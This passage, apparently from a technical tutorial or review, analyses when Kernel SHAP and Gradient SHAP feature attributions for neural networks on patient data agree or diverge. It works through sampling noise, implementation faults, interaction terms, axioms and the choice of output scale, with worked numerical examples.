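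An example in Captum's README unintentionally shows that attributions can add up well while being individually inaccurate. It runs Gradient SHAP on a toy network with four draws and some added noise, and the largest gap between the summed attributions and the change in output is 0.04. Integrated gradients, computed almost exactly for the same inputs, differs by up to 0.58 on a single feature, and for the second input, one feature moves from last place to second. The gaps are small because the network's first layer has no biases and the baselines are close to zero. The output therefore changes at a nearly constant rate along each line from baseline to input, which makes the attributions from every draw add up almost perfectly.

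### Steep steps and hard thresholds

Random draws work worst when the output changes over a very short part of the line. If the whole change happens within 1% of the line, each draw has a 99% chance of missing it. The probability that 200 draws all miss it is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, and for five draws it is about 95%. When all the draws miss, every attribution is zero and the gap equals the whole change in output.

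Even when some draws land in the step, the estimate can be far off. On average, two of the 200 draws land there, but one or four would not be unusual, and the estimate is proportional to that number. Its standard error is about 70% of the correct value. Suppose lactate adds 0.4 to the log-odds, all within the step, while age adds 0.3 evenly along the line. Each draw in the step adds 0.2 to lactate's estimate, so lactate ranks above age only if at least two draws land there. In about 40% of runs, fewer do, and age ranks first. Reducing lactate's standard error to 5% of the correct value would take about 39,600 draws. With 200 evenly spaced points instead of random draws, two would always land in the step.

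A step this narrow is extreme for an MLP on patient data. The output can change more steeply when the probability is explained instead of the log-odds, but usually much less steeply than in this step. If the log-odds rise evenly from −6 to 6, the probability goes from 10% to 90% over about 37% of the line. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates the same pattern in image classifiers, where the output changes rapidly in one region and is flat elsewhere.

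More draws do not help when the model has a hard threshold. Take a rule that adds 0.8 to the log-odds when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. The derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold and does not exist at the threshold. A random position has no chance of landing exactly there, so Gradient SHAP gives lactate zero attribution from this rule. If the patient is above the threshold and the background rows are below it, the attributions leave out the full 0.8 difference. Kernel SHAP captures the jump because it compares outputs from both sides of the threshold.

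When an MLP is built from ReLU or sigmoid units, any hard thresholds come from the surrounding code rather than the network, for example when the code sorts ages into bands or converts a risk into a yes-or-no prediction. Mei and Lin describe the same problem in bank forecasting systems that sort loan balances and other continuous inputs into bands.

Some inputs, such as ventilator use, can only be 0 or 1. The network's output is still continuous between those values, so the attributions still sum correctly. But Gradient SHAP evaluates the network at intermediate values such as 0.4, which never appeared in training, and the attributions depend on how the network behaves there. Kernel SHAP uses only 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues consider the ability to handle discrete features an advantage of Shapley values over gradient-based methods.

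### Optional smoothing

Both Python libraries can add random noise to the patient's values before each draw. The setting is `local_smoothing` in GradientExplainer and `stdevs` in GradientShap, and both default to zero. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an input to reduce visual noise (deel-ai, *SmoothGrad*).

Smoothing changes what the method estimates. In the code of SHAP, the noise $\varepsilon$ enters both the point on the line and the difference from the background row, so the attribution becomes

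$$\mathbb{E}_{b,\,a,\,\varepsilon}\left[(x_i+\varepsilon_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+a(x+\varepsilon-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Gradient SHAP's result is the average explanation for many imaginary patients similar to the real one. The attributions add up to the average prediction for these imaginary patients minus the average background prediction. Drawing more samples will not make them add up to the real patient's prediction minus that background average.

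In the small network, a patient with lactate 0.6 and pressure 0.4 is exactly at the point where the third unit starts to respond. Without smoothing and with the zero row as baseline, that unit contributes nothing and the total is 1.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes about half the copies past that point, and the total rises to about 1.63. The extra 0.23 comes from an interaction that contributes nothing to the patient's actual prediction.

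Captum's convergence delta does not reveal this shift, because it compares each draw with the prediction for the noisy copy. The README example sets the noise to 0.09, so an analyst who copies it turns smoothing on. For a comparison with Kernel SHAP, the noise should be zero.

### Faults that alter the gradients

Gradient SHAP depends on the network's derivatives as well as its outputs, so some coding errors distort it even when the predictions look right:

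- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may still be on. Each draw then uses the gradient of a different network. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns dropout off. It also stops batch normalisation from rescaling each row according to the other rows in its batch.
- Preprocessing may sit outside the network. If the network takes standardised inputs but the code multiplies its gradients by differences in the original units, each attribution is wrong by a factor of that feature's standard deviation. A blood pressure with a standard deviation of 20 would count 20 times too much.
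- Part of the calculation may leave the deep-learning framework, for instance through a conversion to a NumPy array. The framework cannot trace derivatives through that step, so the affected features may get zero.
- The code may explain whichever class scores highest at each point. If the risk of death rises from 10% to 65%, the highest class probability goes from 90% for survival to 65% for death, and the attributions add up to −25 points instead of +55. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, avoids this by keeping the class predicted for the original row throughout.
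- In Captum, setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` skips the multiplication by the difference from the background row. The result ranks features by the average gradient alone and does not satisfy completeness.

Applying a logarithm before the network is valid, but it can change Gradient SHAP's attributions without changing their total. A straight line in log-lactate is a curve in lactate, so if lactate interacts with other features, Gradient SHAP divides the total differently among the features. Kernel SHAP's attributions stay the same because it uses only the patient's values and the background values, never the points between them.

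## When the two must agree and when they cannot

Unlimited sampling removes the noise described in the last two sections, but the two rankings can still differ. From here on, we assume that Kernel SHAP uses every coalition and no feature selection, and that Gradient SHAP averages infinitely many draws with no smoothing. Each method's result is then an average over the background rows, so we can study one row at a time. We call that row the baseline $b$ and the patient $x$.

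### Corners and the diagonal

The values between $b$ and $x$ fill a box with one dimension per feature. Each coalition is a corner of the box, because every feature takes either the patient's value or the baseline's. Kernel SHAP uses only the network's outputs at the corners, while Gradient SHAP uses only the gradients along the diagonal from $b$ to $x$. The corners and the diagonal share only two points, the baseline and the patient, which is why both methods divide the same total, $f(x)-f(b)$.

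A Shapley value averages over all the orders in which features can be added, and each order is a path along the edges of the box. Sundararajan and Najmi connect these paths to the diagonal by splitting each feature's move from baseline to patient into $m$ equal steps and adding every step separately, in random order. As $m$ grows, the paths concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley values approach the integrated gradients. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proves a similar limit for the interaction within a group of features.

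Suppose $f = x_1x_2^2$, with the baseline at zero and the patient at (1, 1). Each feature moves from its baseline value to the patient's value in $m$ equal steps, and the steps of the two features come in random order. Any given step of $x_1$ is equally likely to come after any number of $x_2$'s steps from 0 to $m$, so the attribution of $x_1$ is $(2m+1)/(6m)$. With one step per feature, this is the ordinary Shapley value, 0.5. It falls to 0.417 with two steps and 0.35 with ten, and as $m$ grows it approaches 1/3, the value Gradient SHAP gives.

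### Models on which they agree

In an additive model, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, features don't interact. Adding feature $i$ to a coalition changes the output by $f_i(x_i)-f_i(b_i)$, whichever features are already there, so that is its Shapley value. Along the diagonal from $b$ to $x$, the derivative for feature $i$ depends only on that feature's value, and integrating it also gives $f_i(x_i)-f_i(b_i)$. This holds even when the functions $f_i$ are nonlinear, provided that they have no jumps.

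The methods also agree on multilinear models, which are linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. For example, $x_1x_2$ is multilinear, but $x_1x_2^2$ is not because it is quadratic in $x_2$. To prove the agreement, we pick a position $a$ on the diagonal and independently set each feature to the patient's value with probability $a$ and to the baseline value otherwise. The average value of each feature is then its value at $a$ on the diagonal. Because $f$ is linear in each feature and the features are set independently, the average of $f$ over these random corners equals $f$ at that point. By the same reasoning, the derivative for feature $i$ at that point, multiplied by $x_i-b_i$, equals the average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ over random coalitions $S$ of the other features, drawn the same way.

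A particular coalition of size $s$ comes up with probability $a^s(1-a)^{d-1-s}$. Gradient SHAP averages over all positions, and

$$\int_0^1 a^{s}(1-a)^{d-1-s}\,da=\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!},$$

which is the Shapley weight. The two sets of attributions are therefore identical.

For $x_1x_2$, both methods give each feature its own change multiplied by the average of the other feature's two values. The earlier patient has lactate 1 and pressure 0.6, and the background row is (0.4, 0.2), so lactate gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and pressure gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. They add up to 0.52, the change in the product.

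For any network, we can build a multilinear function that matches its outputs at the corners and interpolates between them. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this construction in 1972. The coin-tossing argument also shows that Kernel SHAP's attributions for the network are exactly the integrated gradients of this function. The methods disagree only because the network behaves differently from the interpolation along the diagonal.

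The two methods also agree on a model that combines additive and multilinear terms by addition, because each method's attributions for a sum of models are the sum of its attributions for each model. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that if the two methods give equal attributions on a smooth function for every possible pair of baseline and patient, the function must be the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one.

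Agreement in a single box is easier to get. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) rescaled the box so that every feature runs from 0 to 1, and showed that the methods agree on any product that applies the same function to each rescaled feature. For example, they agree on $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the patient is at (1, 2) instead, their values differ. Gradient SHAP gives 6.36 and 12.72, while Kernel SHAP gives 7.21 and 11.88. With 100 different background rows there are 100 boxes, so such coincidences rarely help.

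The condition for agreement is even stricter for a ReLU network, which gives equal attributions for every pair of patient and baseline only if it is additive. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, the places where a unit switches on or off, so it cannot contain an exact product such as $x_1x_2$. If a kink depends on two features jointly, we can choose a patient and a baseline so that the line between them runs parallel to the kink and just beside it. Gradient SHAP samples along that line and never crosses the kink, while one of the corners where Kernel SHAP evaluates the network lies beyond it. For one patient and one background row, the two methods still agree whenever no joint kink passes through the box.

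### How each method divides an interaction

With two features, we can say exactly where the difference comes from. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ measures how quickly the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. Its integral over the whole box is the interaction,

$$I=f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,b_2)-f(b_1,x_2)+f(b_1,b_2).$$

Both methods first give each feature the change in the model's output when that feature moves alone from the baseline. Kernel SHAP then splits the interaction $I$ equally between the two features. Gradient SHAP instead divides it along the diagonal, which cuts the box into two triangles. Each feature receives the part of the interaction in the triangle where it has covered a larger share of its distance from baseline to patient than the other feature has. This follows from the identity that Sun and Sundararajan used to prove their theorem.

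This explains the reversal at the end of the first section. The interaction in that network came from the term $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and equaled 2.4 with the zero row as baseline. All of it lies on the kink $x_1+x_2=1$, which crosses the box from (0.4, 0.6) to (1, 0). The diagonal meets the kink at (0.625, 0.375), so 62.5% of the kink inside the box is on lactate's side.

| | Moving alone | Share of interaction, Kernel SHAP | Share of interaction, Gradient SHAP | Total, Kernel SHAP | Total, Gradient SHAP |
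|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Pressure | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Both methods give the same size for the interaction, 2.4, and the same effect for each feature alone. They differ by 0.3 in how they divide the interaction between the features, which is enough to swap their ranking.

### Powers of a feature

For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), the derivatives at position $a$ are $a^2$ for $x_1$ and $2a^2$ for $x_2$. Gradient SHAP averages these to get attributions of 1/3 and 2/3. Kernel SHAP evaluates the function only at the corners, where the product is zero unless both features take the patient's values, so it gives 1/2 to each.

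The general rule covers any monomial, a product of powers. Write $u_i=x_i-b_i$ for each feature's distance from the baseline, and let

$$f=u_1^{m_1}u_2^{m_2}\cdots u_k^{m_k}, \qquad M=m_1+m_2+\cdots+m_k,$$

with every exponent at least 1. At position $a$, feature $i$'s derivative multiplied by its distance is $m_i a^{M-1}f(x)$. The integral of $a^{M-1}$ is $1/M$, so

$$\text{Gradient SHAP: } \frac{m_i}{M}f(x), \qquad \text{Kernel SHAP: } \frac{1}{k}f(x).$$

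Kernel SHAP splits the monomial equally because the output stays at zero until the last of the $k$ features is added. The two methods give the same attributions when all the exponents are equal. When they differ, a small main effect can make the methods rank the features in opposite orders. For example, adding $0.2x_1$ to $x_1x_2^2$ gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 0.53 and 0.67 under Gradient SHAP, but 0.70 and 0.50 under Kernel SHAP.

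The rule applies to powers of the distance from the baseline, so if the baseline is not zero, we must first expand $x_1x_2^2$ in terms of $u_1$ and $u_2$. Only the $u_1u_2^2$ term causes disagreement, and it makes the attributions differ by $u_1u_2^2/6$. Halving both distances cuts that difference to an eighth, while the part of the output that is proportional to distance only halves. For a smooth network, background rows close to the patient should therefore produce closer agreement than distant ones.

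*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that this treatment of monomials, together with linearity and a continuity condition, determines integrated gradients for every analytic function (one that a power series represents). Networks with sigmoid activations are analytic. ReLU networks are not, but smooth approximations to them give the same attributions in the limit, provided the diagonal does not run along a kink.

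They also use the rule to argue for integrated gradients. For $f=x_1^{100}x_2$, with the baseline at zero and the patient at (2, 2), the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, although the function multiplies by $x_1$ a hundred times and by $x_2$ once. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, a division they call "much more equitable". But the exponent depends on how the analyst enters the data. If the input column already contains $x_1^{100}$, the same model becomes a simple product and integrated gradients also give each feature half.

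### When only the order has to match

Two rankings can match even if the attributions behind them differ. Suppose $f=G(\sum_i w_ix_i)$ with $G$ increasing, as in a logistic regression explained as a probability. Feature $i$ moves the sum by $c_i=w_i(x_i-b_i)$. Gradient SHAP multiplies every $c_i$ by the same average slope, so it ranks the features by the size of $c_i$. For Kernel SHAP, the formula for $\phi_i-\phi_j$ in the section on that method compares the outputs when each feature joins the same coalition. Since $G$ is increasing, the feature with the larger $c_i$ always gives the higher output, so it has the larger $\phi$. If every $c_i$ is positive, both methods must therefore produce the same ranking.

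Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of this type, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with the baseline at zero and the patient at (5, 1). Of the total of 216, integrated gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Both methods rank $x_1$ first.

The guarantee fails if some features raise the sum and others lower it. Take a single ReLU unit, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1.1x_2+x_3)$, with the baseline at zero and the patient at (1, 1, 1). The unit stays on along the diagonal, so Gradient SHAP gives 1, −1.1 and 1. Kernel SHAP also uses corners where the unit is off, and adding $x_2$ to reach those corners lowers the output by less than 1.1. It gives 0.8, −0.7 and 0.8. By absolute size, $x_2$ ranks first under Gradient SHAP and last under Kernel SHAP.

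### A complete reversal in a ReLU network

Now consider a network in which the two rankings are exact opposites:

$$f=\min(x_1,x_2)+0.1x_2+0.55x_3, \qquad \min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

For non-negative inputs, an MLP can compute this exactly with four ReLU units in one hidden layer. Their inputs are $x_1$, $x_1-x_2$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and their output weights are 1, −1, 0.1 and 0.55. The baseline is all zeros and the patient is (1, 3, 1). Kernel SHAP needs these eight outputs:

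| Features keeping the patient's values | Input $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 1.30 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 0.85 |
| All | (1, 3, 1) | 1 | 1.85 |

With three features, joining the empty coalition has weight 1/3, joining either one of the other features has weight 1/6, and joining both has weight 1/3. The Shapley values are therefore

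$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(1.30-0.30)+\tfrac16(0.55-0.55)+\tfrac13(1.85-0.85)=0.5,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0.30)+\tfrac16(1.30-0)+\tfrac16(0.85-0.55)+\tfrac13(1.85-0.55)=0.8.$$

Feature 3 adds 0.55 to every coalition, so its Shapley value is 0.55.

The diagonal consists of the points $(a, 3a, a)$. On it, $x_1-x_2=-2a$, which is never positive, so the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ stays off. The gradient is (1, 0.1, 0.55) everywhere on the diagonal. Multiplying by the distances 1, 3 and 1 gives Gradient SHAP's attributions.

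| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 1, 3, 2 |

The disagreement comes entirely from one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which is active at only two corners, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Without that unit, the network would be linear for non-negative inputs, and both methods would give 1, 0.3 and 0.55. Gradient SHAP gives those values even with the unit, because the unit is inactive at the baseline, at the patient and along the straight line between them.

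The background data determine how much of this reversal remains after averaging. Suppose the other background rows are (0, 2, 0). In their boxes, $x_1$ never exceeds $x_2$, so the unit is off at every corner too, and both methods give 1, 0.1 and 0.55. If a share $p$ of the rows are zeros, Kernel SHAP's averages are $1-0.5p$, $0.1+0.7p$ and 0.55. Gradient SHAP ranks the features 1, 3, 2 for every $p$. Kernel SHAP gives the same ranking until $p$ reaches about 64%, when feature 2 overtakes feature 3. Feature 2 overtakes feature 1 at 75%, and the ranking is fully reversed only above 90%.

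### The axioms behind each answer

The two methods give different results in this example because they follow different rules for dividing a total, not because either has made a calculation error. Economists developed both rules to divide joint costs. The argument for each rule starts from axioms, which are properties that a fair division should have.

With a single baseline, both methods satisfy five axioms. Attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline (completeness), interchangeable features are treated equally (symmetry), and a feature the model ignores gets zero (dummy). If a model is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). Switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the model adjusted to match, doesn't change the attributions (affine scale invariance). Sundararajan and Najmi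 showed that adding demand monotonicity to these axioms leaves only the Shapley value, which Kernel SHAP estimates, while adding proportionality leaves only integrated gradients, which Gradient SHAP estimates.

Demand monotonicity requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising a patient's value for that feature must not lower its attribution. Gradient SHAP can violate this. For the model $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and $x_1=1$, feature 2 gets all of the output, 0.9, when $x_2=0.9$, because it is the smaller feature along the whole straight path from the baseline. When $x_2=1.1$, it gets nothing. Kernel SHAP's attribution for feature 2 rises from 0.45 to 0.5 over the same change. Two almost identical patients can therefore have opposite Gradient SHAP rankings. Averaging over varied background rows makes this change more gradual, because the switch happens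 at a different value of $x_2$ for each row.

At exactly $x_2=1$, the diagonal runs along the kink. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use the maximum of two features to point out that the integral does not exist in such a case. Software still returns a number, but the result depends on how the minimum is written. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to zero, so $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ gives all the attribution to feature 1, while $x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ gives it all to feature 2.

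Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The attributions must then be proportional to the patient's values, as in the division of 216 into 180 and 36. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. The axiom makes most sense when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as money from different investors, but age and lactate have different units.

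A model might compute $x_1^2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the day's fluid intake, the baseline is zero and the patient is at (1, 1). Another hospital might record the same intake in two columns, 0.5 for the day shift and 0.5 for the night shift, making the model $(\text{day}+\text{night})^2x_2$. Gradient SHAP gives fluid a total of 2/3 in both versions. Kernel SHAP gives fluid 0.5 as one column but 0.58 as two, and $x_2$ drops from 0.5 to 0.42, even though the patient and the prediction are the same.

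Splitting a feature into parts that sum to the original can therefore change Kernel SHAP's attributions but not Gradient SHAP's. The logarithm in the previous section has the opposite effect.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method with Extensions to Internal Neuron*, found problems in the 2017 and 2020 uniqueness proofs and fixed them by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. This axiom forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values to the patient's. The claim in the previous section that the straight line is the only single path that respects symmetry was also too strong, because other paths can follow the straight line when two features have matching values and leave it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule these paths out by also requiring affine scale invariance. These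 corrections to the proofs don't change the attributions of either method.

### Which answer fits which question

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues discussed $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the patient at (1, 3), the same values as in the reversal. Integrated gradients credit only $x_1$, the critical variable, because it sets the minimum. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither raises the minimum on its own. They called the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi returned to the minimum with the patient at (5, 1) and again found neither view clearly superior. They print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for that case, but their own definition gives 0.5 for each feature.

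The choice is less subjective when the reader has a specific question. In the reversal network, returning feature 2 to its baseline value lowers the output by 1.3, compared with 1.0 for feature 1 and 0.55 for feature 3. Gradient SHAP ranks feature 2 last, so it would mislead someone asking which measurement would lower the risk most if it returned to normal. Kernel SHAP ranks feature 2 first, but it places feature 1 below feature 3 because it also averages over coalitions where feature 1 adds nothing. For a small change in the patient's current values, the gradient is the better guide. Increasing feature 1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, while the same increase in feature 2 raises it by 0.01.

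The main objection to the corners is that they may describe impossible patients. If a patient has a blood pressure of 90/60 and a background row has 150/95, one of the hybrid rows has a systolic pressure of 90 and a diastolic pressure of 95, which cannot occur. Every point on the diagonal has systolic above diastolic, because both ends do. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that inputs unlike the training data could distort Shapley attributions. In the reversal network, Kernel SHAP's ranking depends on the outputs at (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). If no training patient combined a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, the network had no examples from which to learn what to predict there.

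The diagonal has the opposite weakness, since it covers little of the box. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) criticizes the straight line as a shortcut compared with the Shapley value's many paths. If low values of $x_2$ are common among patients with a high $x_1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is an important part of what the network learned, and Gradient SHAP leaves it out for this patient. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

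### From formulas to fitted networks

A neural network only approximates the function behind its data, so the two methods can agree on the true function but disagree on the network. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied agreement on both. It used one baseline row, so Kernel SHAP would estimate its baseline Shapley values and Gradient SHAP would estimate its integrated gradients.

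The paper singles out $\max(x_1,x_2)$ because it arises naturally in ReLU networks. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give $x_1$ its full value when it is the larger of the two and nothing otherwise. (The paper prints the condition as $x_1+x_2>0$, but it should be $x_1-x_2>0$, since the printed version would break completeness.) For two positive values, the Shapley value gives the smaller feature half its own value and the larger feature the rest. At (1, 0.9), integrated gradients give 1 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45. Both methods rank $x_1$ first. But if the model had a third feature with an attribution of 0.3 under both methods, integrated gradients would rank it above $x_2$ and the Shapley value would rank it below.

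For the fitted models, Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with features spread evenly between −1 and 2, trained ReLU networks on them and explained 100 random points against a baseline of 0.5 for every feature. When the true function was additive, small differences remained in the fitted network. Their other true function contained several kinds of interaction:

$$x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_8+x_1x_2+0.5x_3x_4^2+2\max(x_5,x_6)+1.5|x_7+x_8|.$$

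The two methods agree exactly on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in this function, so any difference for those features in the fitted network comes from the fitting. For the other features, the methods already differ on the function itself, and Feng and colleagues found that fitting did not make these differences much larger. They concluded that the differences were "not excessively big".

That conclusion is about the size of the differences, which they show as histograms. They do not compare rankings. The true function allows some large gaps. Over the range they used, the term $0.5x_3x_4^2$ can shift an attribution by at most 0.28, but the term with the maximum can shift one by far more. For a point with $x_5=2$ and $x_6=1.9$, integrated gradients give these features 4.5 and 1.4, while the Shapley values are 3.1 and 2.8. Both methods rank $x_5$ above $x_6$, but any other feature with an attribution between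 1.4 and 2.8 under both methods would change places with $x_6$.

Feng and colleagues recommend the Shapley value for general use, mainly because it also works on tree-based models, but that isn't a reason to prefer it for an MLP.

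## Setting up a fair comparison on clinical data

In the previous section, both methods had the same output, the same baseline and unlimited sampling, so any difference had to come from the methods themselves. With real patient data, the analyst has to arrange those conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a series of checks for two explanations that disagree. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same number and divide it among the same features. The analyst then compares the baselines and the way each method fills in absent features, and finally reruns both methods with more samples to measure the noise. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a disagreement between the methods.

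### Log-odds or probability

A network's log-odds and its probability always rank patients in the same order, but they can rank features differently. Suppose the log-odds are simply $x_1 + x_2$, and the background has two rows:

| | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98201 |
| Background row 1 | (10, 2) | 12 | 0.99999 |
| Background row 2 | (2, −1) | 1 | 0.73106 |

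Each background row differs from the patient in only one feature, so both methods give that feature the whole difference in the model's output. On log-odds, row 1 gives $x_1$ an attribution of −8 and row 2 gives $x_2$ an attribution of 3. The averages over the two rows are −4 and 1.5, so $x_1$ ranks first by magnitude. On probability, the same rows give −0.018 and 0.251, which average to −0.009 and 0.125, so $x_2$ ranks first.

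The two methods agree exactly when run on the same scale, but an analyst who ran one on log-odds and the other on probability would find the ranking reversed and might blame the methods. This happens because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high log-odds. A drop in log-odds from 12 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while a rise from 1 to 4 increases it by 25.

Analysts can easily produce this mismatch by following software examples. KernelExplainer explains whatever function the analyst passes to it, and SHAP's *Iris classification with scikit-learn* passes `predict_proba`, which returns probabilities. The instructions for InterpretML, another explanation library, are to do the same for classification. GradientExplainer takes the network itself and explains the output of its last layer. In PyTorch that output is often the log-odds, because programmers tend to apply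 the sigmoid in the loss function. Someone who follows the usual pattern for each tool can therefore run Kernel SHAP on probability and Gradient SHAP on log-odds.

Kernel SHAP's `link="logit"` option looks like the remedy, but it does something else. According to the SHAP documentation, it computes expectations in probability units and expresses the explanation in log-odds units. The coalition value becomes

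$$v(S)=\mathrm{logit}\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}p\left(x_S,b_{\bar S}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and logit converts a probability to log-odds. The logit of an average is not the average of the logits:

| Features keeping the patient's values | Average probability | Logit of that average | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0.857 | 1.79 | 2.5 |
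| $x_2$ | 0.991 | 4.70 | 8.0 |
| Both | 0.982 | 4.00 | 4.0 |

With the logit link, the Shapley values are −0.39 for $x_1$ and 2.53 for $x_2$. These are in log-odds units, but $x_2$ still ranks first. Even the sign of the total changes, because the patient is 2.5 below the average log-odds but 2.14 above the logit of the average probability. The two calculations give the same values when there is only one background row.

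*Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* uses the logit link to explain a logistic regression. It is a notebook from Alibi, the library that contains Seldon's wrapper. The base value for the high-income class is −1.09, the logit of the average probability (about 25%) over 100 background rows. GradientExplainer has no link setting, so it can't be configured to reproduce this quantity.

To explain log-odds with both methods, the analyst should give Kernel SHAP a function that returns the network's output before the sigmoid. Converting each row's probability back to log-odds inside that function also works until the probability rounds to exactly 1, which happens at log-odds of about 17 in single precision.

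In a network with one output for death and another for survival, the log-odds of death are the difference between the two scores, $z_{\text{death}}-z_{\text{survival}}$. Adding the same function of age to both scores would not change any prediction, but it would change the attribution to age if only the death score were explained. GradientExplainer's `ranked_outputs=1` setting further complicates the comparison because it explains each patient's highest-scoring output, which is survival for most patients in a mortality model.

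Completeness provides a quick test for all of these mismatches. In the example, the attributions sum to −2.5 on log-odds, 0.116 on probability and 2.14 with the logit link, so comparing the sums before the rankings would reveal the error.

Neither probability nor log-odds is the correct scale. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, note that a partial sum of attributions on the probability scale can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Log-odds avoid this problem, but people find contributions to log-odds hard to interpret, and Aas, Jullum and Løland call the choice more practical than mathematical. Log-odds also have an advantage for comparing methods, because the sigmoid creates interactions on the probability scale even when a model's log-odds are additive. The two methods can therefore differ on probability where they would agree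 exactly on log-odds.

### How many background rows

A fair comparison uses the same background rows for both methods, because a different sample can change a ranking even when the method stays the same. Analysts are likely to use a small sample for Kernel SHAP and a large one for Gradient SHAP, as the gestational diabetes and fetal monitoring studies in the first section did, because extra rows slow down only Kernel SHAP.

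Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured how much the size of the background data can affect feature rankings. They used 44,918 intensive-care admissions, of which 3,958 ended in death, and trained an MLP with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units on 70% of the admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds, ranked 21 variables on the remaining 30% of admissions, and compared every pair of rankings. They used Deep SHAP, a third estimator that passes contributions backwards through the network's layers.

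They scored agreement separately in each quarter of the ranking and averaged the results. The Jaccard index measures how much the two rankings overlap in the variables they place in a quarter, regardless of order. It averaged 0.868 with 100 rows and 0.924 with 1,000. A second score, adapted from the BLEU score for machine translation, measures how often neighbouring pairs appear in the same order in both rankings. It averaged 0.432 with 100 rows and 0.644 with 1,000.

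The BLEU figures overstate how well the rankings agree. The score takes the fourth root of the share of matching pairs, so one match out of five gives a score of 0.67. An average of 0.432 therefore means that in at least a third of the comparisons, a quarter of the ranking shared no neighbouring pairs. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 100 rows, the Jaccard index was 0.903 in the top quarter, 0.787 in the second and 0.950 in the bottom one.

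These scores come from one network and a different estimator, so they do not transfer directly to Kernel SHAP or Gradient SHAP. But those methods also average over background rows, and the averages differ between small samples. According to the SHAP documentation, 100 rows give a good estimate of the average output and 1,000 a very good one. Yuan and colleagues found that the exact order of variables still varied at 1,000 rows.

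When both functions are given the same 1,000 background rows, Kernel SHAP uses all of them, but Gradient SHAP's default of 200 random draws would leave about 820 unused for a given patient. The analyst should therefore raise the number of draws along with the size of the background, or loop over the rows and compute integrated gradients for each one.

### Which patients, and in what proportions

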